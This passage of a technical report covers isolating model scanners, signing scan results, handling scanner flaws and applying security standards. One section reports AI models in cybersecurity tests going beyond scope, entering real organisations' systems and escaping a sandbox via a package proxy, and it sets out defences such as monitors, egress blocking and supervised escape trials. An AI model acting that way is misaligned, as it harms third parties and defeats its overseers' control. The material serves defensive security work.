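A converter's output is also harder to check than a scan report because it is about 15 GB of weights. Malicious code could alter those weights or write a file that isn't valid safetensors. A simple parser on a separate machine can check the format, and a second conversion with a restricted loader can check the weights.

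All three attacks can produce a false clean verdict, which isolation can't prevent. The company can reduce the harm by running a second, different check in a separate virtual machine, so that one hijacked scan can't approve a file alone. It can also keep restricting a model after the model passes, especially if it is still in pickle format.

### CodeRabbit's later architecture

In September 2025, CodeRabbit, the code review service whose keys Kudelski's researchers had reached through RuboCop, described its new architecture in *Our security posture* (Gill, Khanna and Loker, 2025). The company says it creates a separate sandbox for each review, with no long-lived keys and no access to CodeRabbit's internal services. Before each deployment, automatic checks confirm that no service can bypass the sandbox or run with extra privileges, which addresses the oversight that had left RuboCop exposed.

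| Feature | The design for scanning a model | CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One file | One review |
| Fetching | A separate job | Inside the sandbox |
| Credentials | None | A short-lived token for one customer's repository |
| Internal network | None | Blocked |
| Internet | None | Available when tools need it |

CodeRabbit's sandbox has to be more open because its tools search the web and collect background information about the code. A hijacked tool could still send the customer's code to an outside server. It could also use the token until the review ends, and the damage would depend on whether the token allows changes or only reading.

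An attacker in the sandbox would find the customer's code but none of CodeRabbit's own keys, so Gill and colleagues' claim that the attacker would find "nothing of value" is only partly true. An attack like the one in January 2025 would now expose one repository instead of potentially a million. A separate job that fetches the repository could keep the token out of the sandbox too, but any tool that needs more of the repository partway through would have to request it from that job.

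The post describes what CodeRabbit built and mentions routine testing by outside firms, but does not give the results. Customers therefore have to take it largely on trust that these controls work.

### Running a model that can use tools

Some tests run the model itself and give it tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The sandbox then has to contain whatever the model does with them, often for many hours. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several test environments it had believed to be closed were connected to the internet.

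An outside partner, Irregular, supplied the environments, and the tests measured how well models could break into computers. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. In fact they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems.

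On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. Its first review had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Such reviews are useful, but in this case they came months after the damage.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also criticises the models' conduct, but the configuration error was much easier to detect. A single attempt to reach an outside server before each test would probably have revealed it.

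Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow stricter rules:

- A cybersecurity test runs without internet access by default, and the only permitted outside connection goes to the model's own service.
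- The keys for that service stay outside the sandbox.
- Someone verifies the configuration before every evaluation.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not access.
- A monitor watches the run and stops it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

A company testing a downloaded model can isolate the environment completely, because it runs the weights on its own machines and doesn't need to contact the model's maker. The program that runs the model can sit outside the sandbox and pass commands in and results out, so that the model's commands can't alter that program or its records.

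#### Connections that someone allowed on purpose

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had enabled internet access in its cybersecurity tests, as was then standard. In nine of 43 runs, a Claude model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. A check for accidental connections would not have flagged the internet access, because it was deliberate. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard.

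In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and then entered Hugging Face's production systems. According to *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026), the weak point was a package proxy, a server that fetches software on a sandbox's behalf. OpenAI had installed the proxy so that the models could get the tools they needed, but it contained a flaw that nobody knew about.

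Vuksan, whose company ReversingLabs sells file inspection, concludes that organisations should inspect every package before a model can use it. That would help against malicious packages, but it wouldn't have fixed the proxy. Any service a sandbox can contact is part of its boundary and needs the same care as the hypervisor. It is safer to install the necessary packages in the image beforehand and provide no proxy. If the model must be able to choose packages during the test, the proxy can serve a fixed collection from a machine that has no internet connection.

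Anthropic tightened its rules again in October by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). On October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) had reported further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company judged the impact to be minimal.

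This makes some tests less realistic, since a model may behave differently on a saved copy of a website than on the live one. For most companies that want to know whether a downloaded model is safe to use, a local copy or a simulated service should be enough. If a test requires the live internet, a company can restrict the sandbox to named addresses and have a person watch the run. However, the August and October measures suggest that Anthropic found exceptions hard to control.

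### Testing that the isolation works

A company can test most of these controls by starting the environment exactly as it would for a real scan, but with a small test program in place of the scanner:

| Test from inside the environment | Expected result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Contact a server that the company controls outside its network, both by name and by numerical address | Both attempts fail | An open route to the internet |
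| Contact an internal server and the cloud provider's address for issuing credentials | Both attempts fail | Access to the internal network or to cloud keys |
| List all environment variables and readable files | No keys, and no models except the one under test | Credentials or folders that the host passed in by mistake |
| Write to the model file, the scanner and its rules | Every attempt fails | Input or tools that a hijacked scanner could alter |
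| Use more memory, time or disk space than the limits allow | The host stops the job and blocks the file | Limits that exist only in the scanner's settings |
| Leave a marker file, then look for it in the next environment | The file is gone | An environment that the host reuses |

A connection from the analysis environment can fail simply because the outside server is switched off, so the company should make the same attempt from a machine with internet access and confirm that it succeeds. It should also check the outside server's log, because a message can get out even when no reply comes back. Networks often have two addressing systems, IPv4 and IPv6, and a firewall may block only one, so the company has to test both.

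Some mistakes depend on the sandbox. gVisor has a quick trial command that, by default, gives the program read-only access to the host's entire file system, including any keys stored there. Its developers recommend testing it through Docker instead, which exposes only the folders that the company specifies. They also describe how to confirm that gVisor is running by reading the kernel's log from inside the container. gVisor returns invented start-up messages, such as "Committing treasure map to memory". A real Linux log, or a refusal, suggests that the container started without gVisor.

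The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the image, the host or the network. It should also run the connection tests before every batch, because they take seconds and an environment that was closed last month may have been opened since. If an outside partner provides the environment, the company that supplies the model should run the tests too. Anthropic and Irregular each had people who could have checked the connection, but both assumed it was closed, so the error remained.

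These tests find access that was left open, but not unknown flaws in the sandbox itself. To look for those flaws, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test examine the configuration and then try to escape. Humans supervise the attempt closely, and the model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. A failed escape is limited evidence that the sandbox is secure, because a later model or a more persistent attacker may find a flaw that this model missed.

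For that reason, the company also needs a control that doesn't depend on the sandbox. The network around the host can block all outgoing traffic by default, as Anthropic says its computing clusters now do, and raise an alert at any attempt. The company can also leave a decoy key on the host that grants no access and triggers an alarm when someone uses it. An isolated scan should never try to send outgoing traffic or use the key, so a single alert is a reason to stop scanning and investigate.

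## How can later steps trust a scan result?

A company may scan a model and load it on a server three weeks later. By then, someone may have replaced the file in storage, or a researcher may have found a flaw in the scanner. The scan result may also belong to a different file with the same name, for instance if the author uploaded a new version between two downloads.

A digest guards against loading a replaced or wrong file. The scanning job records the digest of the file it scanned. The server later computes the digest of its own copy and refuses to load it unless a scan result exists for that digest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition for AI security, recommends verifying a model as close as possible to its use, ideally just before it is loaded from disk into memory. Verification adds about a minute for a 15 GB model.

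Many models consist of several files, and a scan result for the weights doesn't cover the chat template. CoSAI suggests listing every file with its digest and then computing a single digest for the whole list. If anyone changes a file, the list's digest changes too.

Converting a scanned pickle file to safetensors produces a file with a different digest, so the scan result can no longer be matched to the file in use by digest alone. The company therefore needs a conversion record containing both digests. Without one, nobody can tell later which scan applies to that file.

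### What a scan record has to contain

These two invented records describe scans of two PyTorch files on the same afternoon:

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Model file's digest | 3f9a… | c027… |
| Scanner | picklescan 1.0.2, from the image with digest 81c4… | picklescan 1.0.2 |
| Rules | The list built into version 1.0.2 | |
| Settings | No exclusions, 15-minute limit | |
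| Files scanned | 1 of 1 | |
| Errors | None | |
| Skipped parts | 290 blocks of raw weights, which contain no pickle | |
| Infected files | 0 | 0 |
| Time (UTC) | 10 February 2026, 14:02 to 14:03 | 10 February 2026, 14:10 |

The first record gives the image's digest as well as the scanner's version because the image also contains Python, and a different version of Python can change how picklescan reads a file. It also gives the reason parts were skipped, so a reader can judge whether the omission matters. The start and end times provide a rough check on the scan, since reading 15 GB takes longer than one second.

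The second record comes from a scan that never finished, but a hurried reader might accept it because it has a correct digest, a named scanner and no infected files. OSV's *Picklescan (scan_pytorch) Bypass via dynamic eval MAGIC_NUMBER* (2026) shows that Picklescan can report zero infected files after an error. A script that saved only that number would produce the second record.

ModelAudit's pickle scanner makes this mistake harder to make. According to PyPI's *modelaudit-picklescan*, each report has a status (complete, inconclusive or error) and a separate verdict (clean, suspicious, malicious or unknown). The verdict can be "clean" only if the status is "complete" and there are no findings. The report also includes errors and the number of bytes scanned.

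These results depend on the scanner's settings. By default, the scanner treats a scan as partial after one million pickle instructions, so a file could be inconclusive under that limit but clean under a higher one. A company can save a copy of its settings with each result. Palo Alto Networks' *Enhanced Scan Results and Remediation Guidance* describes doing this for the rules of a commercial model scanner.

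### Signed statements about files

Anyone with write access to where a company stores its scan records can change them undetected unless the company signs them. The in-toto project defines a common format for signed statements about software, called attestations. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as having a subject (the digests of the files it concerns), a type and the contents. For a model scan, the subject is the model file's digest and the contents are the rest of the scan record.

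Programs match a statement to a file purely by digest. The file's name is optional, and in-toto gives the example of vulnerability scans, whose results apply whatever the file is called.

A statement can list several digests of one file, computed by different methods, and a match on any one of them is enough. If one of the methods is MD5, an attacker can prepare two files with the same MD5 digest, submit the harmless one for scanning, and later substitute the other. Users of the format choose the methods, so a company should accept only strong ones, such as SHA-256.

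Cosign has a format for vulnerability scans, with fields for the scanner, its database version, its parameters and the start and end times. The specification explicitly requires only the two times. The format has no separate field for errors or skipped parts, so a company has to record them in the general results field.

A record can follow this format and still be of little use. The sample in Trivy's *Cosign Vulnerability Attestation* has a blank database version, no parameters, and start and end times that are identical to the microsecond. The result inside it is dated eleven months before those times. The sample is from 2022, and newer versions of Trivy may fill in more. Cosign could still sign such a record, but a company couldn't use it to find scans made with a faulty database. In-toto's own format for vulnerability scans, shown in a sample in puerco (2025), *VulnsV2*, also has a field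 for the database's last update, so a reader could tell if a scanner had been using old rules.

### Why the signing key belongs outside the sandbox

Trivy's instructions give one command to scan and another to sign the result. If a company runs both in the same environment, a file that hijacks the scanner can steal the signing key. The attacker can then sign clean verdicts for any number of models until the company stops trusting that key. Replacing the key with a short-lived identity token doesn't solve the problem, because the TanStack attacker copied such a token from a machine's memory.

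The host should therefore sign the record after it has shut down the scanner's virtual machine. In SLSA Build Level 3, the platform likewise signs with keys that the build can't reach. A hijacked scanner can still return a false report about the file it was given, but it can't sign anything about other files.

The company has to word the signed statement carefully. For the first record above, it could truthfully state:

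- The host attached the file with digest 3f9a… to a virtual machine started from the image with digest 81c4….
- The host applied the listed settings and limits.
- The virtual machine finished at 14:03 and returned a report with a particular digest.
- The report listed no infected files.

A scan result can't prove that the model is safe, or even that the result reflects what the scanner found, because a file that hijacked the scanner could have written that result.

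Some organisations sign reports from scanners they didn't run. houba's *Scan attestation predicate (/scan/v1)*, a format for signed scan summaries, discloses in its description of the scanner field that houba "did not run" the scanner. The summary includes the original report's digest, so a reader can check that the report is the one houba summarised.

### Verification Summary Attestations

Having every server check the scan record, the conversion record and the publisher's signature before loading a model would be slow and error-prone. SLSA's *Verification Summary Attestation* describes how to delegate this work to a verifier, a service that checks the evidence against a policy and signs a short statement that the file passed or failed.

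The server then has to check only that statement:

1. The signature comes from a verifier that the company trusts.
2. The digest in the statement matches the file.
3. The statement has the expected type and concerns the intended use, such as the company's internal model store.
4. The result is "PASSED", at the level the company requires.

SLSA's levels describe how a file was built, not whether it was scanned. A company can define its own level for scanned models, as long as the level's name doesn't begin with "SLSA_".

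The time of verification, the verifier's version and the list of evidence are all optional in a SLSA summary. SLSA permits short summaries partly so that suppliers can keep details of their build process confidential. But if a scanner turns out to be faulty, a summary without the list of evidence gives no way to trace an accepted model back to its scan. A company should include all three items in its own summaries. A customer who receives only a supplier's short summary has to rely on the supplier to find the affected models.

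SLSA warns that these summaries offer no protection if someone compromises the verifier. The verifier needs at least as much protection as the host that signs the scan records, because it can approve any model.

### Signed models and scanned models

Publishers can also sign the models they release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher's software lists the digest of every file in the model, puts the list in an in-toto statement and signs it, either through Sigstore or with a traditional key. The signature is a separate file, so the method works for any model format. Users recompute the digests and compare them with the signed list.

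NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. It has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Pearcy reported in July 2025, in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, that Google was testing OMS on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also presents the work there as an experiment. Neither CoSAI nor Pearcy names Hugging Face as an adopter, so a company that downloads models from the Hugging Face Hub shouldn't count on finding an OMS signature.

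A signature and a scan answer different questions about a model:

| Situation | Signature check | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker publishes a malicious pickle model and signs it from their own account | Passes, unless the company requires a particular publisher | May detect the code |
| Someone changes the weights in a copy of a well-known safetensors model | Fails | Finds nothing, because the file contains no code |
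| A trusted publisher unknowingly signs a model that contains malicious code | Passes | May detect the code |

Pearcy recommends doing both and cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which malicious updates went undetected for months partly because they had valid signatures. Pearcy's company, HiddenLayer, helped develop OMS and sells a model scanner, so it benefits from this advice, but the examples in the table support the advice.

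A website that distributes signed models could still alter one and delete its signature file. Users would notice only if they refused unsigned models from the model's publisher, so CoSAI goes too far when it claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of such tampering.

Scan results should be kept separate from the publisher's signature. In the model-signing project discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that people will keep adding scan results after a model's release. If the signature covered the file that collects those results, each addition would invalidate it. Ralphbean proposes separate attestations and suggests that users require the kinds they need from signers they trust. A model without a required scan result would then fail the check, even if its publisher's signature is valid.

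### A recall after a scanner flaw

On 18 February 2026, OSV published its entry on the flaw behind the second record above, which Picklescan 1.0.3 fixed. The entry includes a machine-readable list of the 38 affected versions, from 0.0.1 to 1.0.2, so a company can automatically check its scan records against it.

Suppose the company has accepted 400 models:

| What the records show | Models | Action |
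|---|---|---|
| An affected version, with an error or a missing file count | 6 | Block at once, then scan again |
| An affected version, with a completed scan | 294 | Scan again |
| No scanner version | 15 | Scan again |
| A different scanner that shares no code with picklescan | 25 | None for this flaw |
| Safetensors from the start, with no pickle files | 60 | None for this flaw |

The first six models are the most urgent because this flaw made picklescan stop with an error. A company that had always blocked models whose scans failed would have none like these. At one minute each, the 315 new scans take just over five hours on one machine.

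For a converted model, the company has to scan the original pickle file again, not the safetensors copy. It should keep the original in separate storage that no other job can load from. If it has deleted the original, it can download the file again and use the digest to confirm that the file is the same.

Searching scan records for "picklescan" may not find every affected model. According to OSV, the parsing error that picklescan shared with ModelScan also affected Hugging Face's online pickle scanners. A company that had relied on a result from the Hub would have needed to rescan those models too, so records should name the detection code inside a product as well as the product.

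The company would soon have had to scan all 315 models again, along with any it had accepted since. On 3 March, GitLab's *PickleScan has multiple stdlib modules with direct RCE not in blocklist* (2026) reported the gaps in version 1.0.3's list of forbidden functions. Version 1.0.4 closed them, along with a similar gap that OSV's *CVE-2026-53873* describes. This time the company couldn't have told from its records which models were most urgent, because the faulty scans had finished without errors.

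Public databases can also be slow to list a flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-152* (2025), which covers picklescan's failure on archives with wrong checksums, appeared on 17 September 2025, 15 days after the fix. When a full scan takes only a few hours, it is simpler to rescan every accepted pickle file after each scanner update and use the published flaws to decide which models to block in the meantime.

If a new scan finds malicious code, that code may already have run, so the company needs to do more than block the model. It needs a log of which machines loaded each digest, including the machine that converted the file. It should treat those machines as compromised, replace any keys they could reach, and discard the models they converted.

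## What do standards ask of security tools, and is it done?

Published guidance recommends many of the checks that would have caught or limited the failures described so far, but most organisations have no legal duty to follow it. It also covers scanning models more fully than checking the scanner. Carmakers, aircraft makers and forensic laboratories have long had formal ways to decide how far to trust a tool, and a company can adapt part of their approach to model scanners.

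### NIST's advice on development tools

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency that writes technical standards, published the final text of version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF, SP 800-218) in February 2022. The framework lists practices for organisations that make software.

One task in NIST's guidance is to follow recommended security practices when deploying, operating and maintaining tools. NIST's examples include assessing each tool's security, replacing vulnerable tools, monitoring tool logs for unusual behaviour, and regularly verifying the integrity and provenance of tools. A scanner that runs in an automated job is a tool in this sense, so the advice covers checking its digest and signature.

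All the examples in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) are optional. NIST tells organisations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility, and says it doesn't intend the framework as a checklist. So a company can claim to follow the SSDF without ever verifying a scanner's signature. A customer would need to ask specifically whether the company does this check.

Another task is to separate and protect each environment used in software development. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft open for comment until 30 January 2026, suggests separating the components within each environment as well as the environments themselves, and allowing only the internet access that the work requires. LiteLLM's pipeline lacked this separation and ran its scanner alongside its publishing passwords.

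The draft also adds a task on improving development environments as threats change. Its first example is adding scanning tools, or adjusting existing ones, to look for malicious content in files from suppliers. A new scanner becomes part of a company's trusted computing base, so even a company that adds one in a hurry after an incident should assess it as carefully as any other tool.

### What the AI companion adds

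NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered SP 800-218A, extends the SSDF to AI models. It distinguishes recommendations, which organisations should follow, from considerations, which they should think about following. These items bear most directly on model scanning:

| Subject | NIST's advice | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired models | Scan and thoroughly test them for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use | Recommendation |
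| All models | Scan them for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors | Recommendation |
| Toolchains | Verify their security as often as the risk warrants | Recommendation |
| Execution environments | Separate them from each other as far as feasible | Consideration |
| Model storage formats | Use formats that reduce or remove ways to introduce malicious content | Consideration |
| AI models in security decisions | Check that none makes a significant decision without a human involved | Consideration |

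The two items on scanning models don't explain how to measure what a scanner misses, what to do when a scan fails, or where to run the scanner. The items on toolchains and environments cover some of this, but only for readers who realise that the scanner is part of the toolchain. A company that reads only the scanning items could run an untested scanner in the same environment as its access keys and still truthfully report that it scans every model.

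The advice on storage formats deserves more weight than NIST gives it. NIST places it under a low-priority task about compilers and build tools, but rates both tasks that call for scanning as high priority. A company that accepts only safetensors weights does not need a scanner to find malicious pickle instructions in them.

The item on human involvement is a further reason to have a person review the suspicious files that DITTO's language model clears.

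NIST's companion covers developing models and building them into other software, but not deploying or operating AI systems. It therefore covers scanning a downloaded model before putting it into a product, but probably not the check a server makes each time it loads the model.

### Requirements that an assessor can test

OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including a chapter on the model supply chain and another on infrastructure, configuration and deployment. OWASP words each requirement so that an assessor can test whether a system meets it, whereas NIST describes aims and leaves the method open.

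Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. The standard is voluntary, but a buyer can cite individual requirements when evaluating a supplier.

A requirement that is easy to test can still miss a problem. For example, OWASP asks assessors to verify that AI agents' identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule. Aqua rotated its credentials after the first Trivy incident, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at once. An assessor who checked only for a schedule could have missed that.

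The standard covers AI-enabled systems. DITTO is such a system because it uses a language model, but picklescan is an ordinary program. An assessor would therefore have to treat picklescan as part of the AI system it protects, or use another standard to examine it.

HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, has drafted a requirement that organisations inspect downloaded models, the software packages they use to create, train or deploy models, and language model tools such as plug-ins, and then act on the results. The wording clearly covers PyTorch, but it may not cover model scanners, which don't create, train or deploy models. Adding "or inspect" to the list of purposes would make clear that scanners are included.

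### A binding order after the Trivy attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Under its Binding Operational Directive 22-01, federal civilian agencies must deal with each listed vulnerability by a deadline. The directive does not bind other organisations, but CISA's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026) "strongly urges" all organisations to prioritise the same repairs.

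CISA added the Trivy compromise to its catalogue on 26 March 2026 and gave agencies until 9 April to act, according to *CVE-2026-33634* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. Agencies had to apply the vendor's mitigations, follow the directive's cloud-service guidance where it applied, or stop using the product if no mitigation was available. A copy of the catalogue entry in GCVE, another vulnerability database, includes a note from CISA that full remediation also requires following further guidance from the vendor.

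That guidance matters because installing a clean version of Trivy doesn't make a stolen key safe. According to NVD's description, anyone who may have run a malicious version should treat every secret the affected jobs could reach as exposed and replace it immediately. The description also suggests looking for an unexpected repository named "tpcp-docs", which can indicate that the malicious code stole secrets. The entry's list of affected software later grew to include the two malicious LiteLLM versions, so an agency that searched only for Trivy could have overlooked them.

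The order came too late to prevent the theft. Trivy's maintainers and PyPI had already taken down the malicious versions of Trivy and LiteLLM before the listing. The order could still limit the harm by making agencies look for exposed systems, but it concerned one compromised product and created no general duty to verify scanners.

NVD also advises projects to pin GitHub components to exact commits, although old pins of trivy-action had failed to protect their users.

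### How other industries qualify their tools

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. Before relying on a software tool, a manufacturer has to consider whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. It also has to judge how likely somebody is to prevent or notice the tool's mistake. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

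| Could the tool's fault affect safety? | Confidence in preventing or detecting the mistake | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a higher tool confidence level (TCL) means the tool needs more evidence behind it. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels, the manufacturer can cite evidence from past use, evaluate how the tool was developed, test the tool, or choose one developed to a safety standard. For the most dangerous functions of a car, ISO 26262 favours testing and development to a safety standard over a good record.

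DO-330 is the corresponding document for aircraft software. Developers use it when a tool replaces or automates a required task and nobody separately verifies the tool's output. It has five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The levels below are for software whose failure could be catastrophic, with the nearest equivalent in model handling:

| What the aircraft tool does | Level | Equivalent for models |
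|---|---|---|
| Produces something that becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | A converter that writes the weights everyone will use |
| Checks the software, and its result justifies reducing some other check | TQL-4 | A scanner whose clean verdict lets a company skip the test run |
| Checks the software without reducing other checks | TQL-5 | A scanner that the company uses alongside a test run |

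By this reasoning, a company should examine its converter more closely than its scanner, because a faulty converter can create a problem in a file, while a faulty scanner can miss one that is already there. The table also shows that a scanner needs more scrutiny once a company uses its results as a reason to drop another safeguard, even if the scanner hasn't changed.

The car and aircraft schemes both require more evidence when an undetected error could do more harm, and they define levels that an outsider can check. NIST applies the same principle when it recommends verifying toolchains as often as the risk warrants, but it leaves each organisation to decide how often that is.

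For forensic laboratories, NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme writes a specification for a type of tool, such as a program that copies a suspect's disk, and derives test cases from it. Testers run individual products through those cases, and the published reports describe any failures. A laboratory reads the report and decides whether the failures matter for its work. The programme doesn't grade a tool by the harm its errors could do.

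Model scanners would benefit from a similar programme. Most published error rates come from teams testing their own tools. An independent tester could run every scanner on the same files and count failed scans the same way. Attackers could read the results too, so the tester would have to give each scanner's makers time to fix serious gaps before publishing details.

### A model scanner under the car standard

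A fault in a scanner can have the effect ISO asks about, because a scanner that misses a malicious file can let it run. The level then depends on what happens after the scan.

Suppose a company loads every file the scanner passes onto a server that holds access keys, with PyTorch's restriction turned off. If the scanner misses a malicious file, nothing is likely to catch the mistake before the code runs, so the scanner is at TCL3. Another company uses the same scanner but loads the files with PyTorch's restricted loader, in a sandbox that has no keys. The loader stopped all 84 malicious models in the test by Kellas and colleagues, so medium confidence that a mistake would be caught seems reasonable, and the scanner is at TCL2.

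For the second company, adding the loader may take less work than gathering enough evidence to trust the scanner alone. But the company then has to assess the loader too, because it now depends on it. If the company later moves the loader out of the sandbox to speed up loading, it should review both tools again, because an error in the loader could then expose the company's keys.

The company can write this assessment on one page that lists the tool and version, what the company uses it for, the harm a missed file could do, and the later step that should catch the mistake. The last entry is probably the most useful, because whoever fills it in has to check that the later step exists.

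### What fits badly when an attacker chooses the file

ISO 26262 deals mainly with accidental faults. A compiler for a car's brake software may contain a bug, but the software's developers aren't trying to trigger it. A scanner's errors are different because whoever wrote a malicious file may have searched for them.

Past use is weaker evidence of a scanner's reliability when attackers can choose its input. A scanner may have handled 10,000 files without a known mistake, but an attacker can build the next file to contain something that none of those files did. Tests with malformed files and known attacks provide better evidence, although they cover only the cases that somebody thought of or a fuzzer generated.

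It also makes a later check less dependable than it appears, because an attacker can test a file against both the scanner and the loader in advance. A company should therefore claim high confidence only if the later check works differently from the scanner and would limit the harm even if it failed to recognise the attack.

The car scheme grades a tool by the effect of its wrong output, which is its greatest limitation here. The malicious trivy-action would have looked harmless by that measure, because it reported correctly while it stole passwords. A company can correct for this by grading each tool twice, once for what would happen if its verdict were wrong and once for what the tool could read or change if an attacker controlled it. A scanner with no keys and no network connection would get a low grade for access but might still get a high one for its verdict.

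Frequent updates are another difficulty, because confidence in a tool normally applies to one version in one configuration. Car and aircraft developers can therefore have good reasons to keep an old compiler for years. But Picklescan had 22 releases between January 2025 and early March 2026, many of which fixed gaps in detection, so keeping a qualified version would have meant keeping known flaws. The company needs automated tests that it can repeat for each release, as in the validation procedure described earlier, instead of one large assessment.

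### How much of this happens in practice

The incidents show how easily these practices lapse, but not how common the practices are. LiteLLM ran Trivy without pinning its version, while k8gb pinned trivy-action and then let an update tool replace the pin. Proulx counted more than 10,000 workflows that refer to trivy-action, but didn't separate those that name an exact commit from those that use a tag.

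Signing has been easier to measure because registries keep the signatures. In 2023, before it stopped accepting new PGP signatures, PyPI examined three years of them. It found about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys, but only 36% of the keys allowed any meaningful verification. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. PyPI's newer attestations avoid the problem of missing keys, but these figures show that counting signatures without trying to verify them can be misleading.

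*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) compared Maven Central (for Java software), PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face, and found that a registry's rules influenced signing more than news of attacks or new engineering standards did. Mandatory signing increased the number of signatures, and dedicated tools improved their quality. Maintainers who had started signing tended to continue, so the initial effort seems to be the main obstacle.

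For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2025), Kalu and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners from 13 organisations. They described technical, organisational and human obstacles to signing, and disagreed about how important it is. These interviews can explain why an organisation might not sign its software, but the sample is too small to estimate how many organisations don't.

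Neither study measures how often users of a scanner verify its signature before running it. A signature helps only if somebody checks it, so counting signatures would overstate the protection. PyPI's publishing job creates attestations automatically, but users have to check them by hand. If the installer checked them by default and blocked any mismatch, far more people would benefit from existing signatures.

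### Who should bear the cost?

Small teams can reasonably object that this is too much work. Suppose a team of three spends 40 hours building a set of test files and an isolated environment, then two hours on each of 20 scanner updates in a year. The total is 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person. If the team downloads only four models that year, it spends 20 hours per model and might decide to skip the checks.

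NIST allows for this by telling organisations to consider cost and feasibility. But a team's size is a poor guide to the harm its unchecked scanner could cause, because an attacker who steals a small team's publishing password can reach everyone who uses its software, as happened with LiteLLM.

Sharing the work is better than skipping it. Booth and colleagues' examples include a repository of vetted open-source components, a list of approved versions with their provenance, and existing results from commercial vetting services. A company could apply the same idea to models with one internal registry that scans, converts and records each model for all its teams. If 100 teams each spent 80 hours on checks, the total would be 8,000 hours. A registry could spend 800 hours, ten times as much as any single team, and still save 90% of the total.

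The registry also concentrates the risk. Suppose it misses one dangerous file in ten, and each of the 100 teams would miss the same share on its own. If the teams' errors were unrelated, about ten teams would accept any given dangerous file. With the registry, all 100 teams would accept one dangerous file in ten, and none would accept the others. The average is the same, but the worst case is much worse, and an attacker has only one set of checks to defeat.

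The teams would probably have made related errors, because many would have installed the same free scanner. A registry that runs several different checks may therefore lose little variety and detect problems much better. The registry can also recall a model from every team at once if its log shows which teams downloaded the model.

A public hub such as Hugging Face could spread the cost even further, but it would need to accept more responsibility. NIST advises customers of shared services to agree with the provider on who performs each task and how the provider will confirm that it did its share. Someone who downloads a free model has no such agreement, and Hugging Face leaves the final check to the user. The hub's scans can reduce a small team's work, but the team can't assume that anyone else will do the rest.

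A small team that relies on a registry or hub can still take a few precautions of its own. It can prefer safetensors, use a restricted loader for any remaining pickle files, compare digests before loading, and keep access keys away from the job that opens the model. These steps take much less time than validating a scanner, and most of them still help if the shared scanner is wrong.
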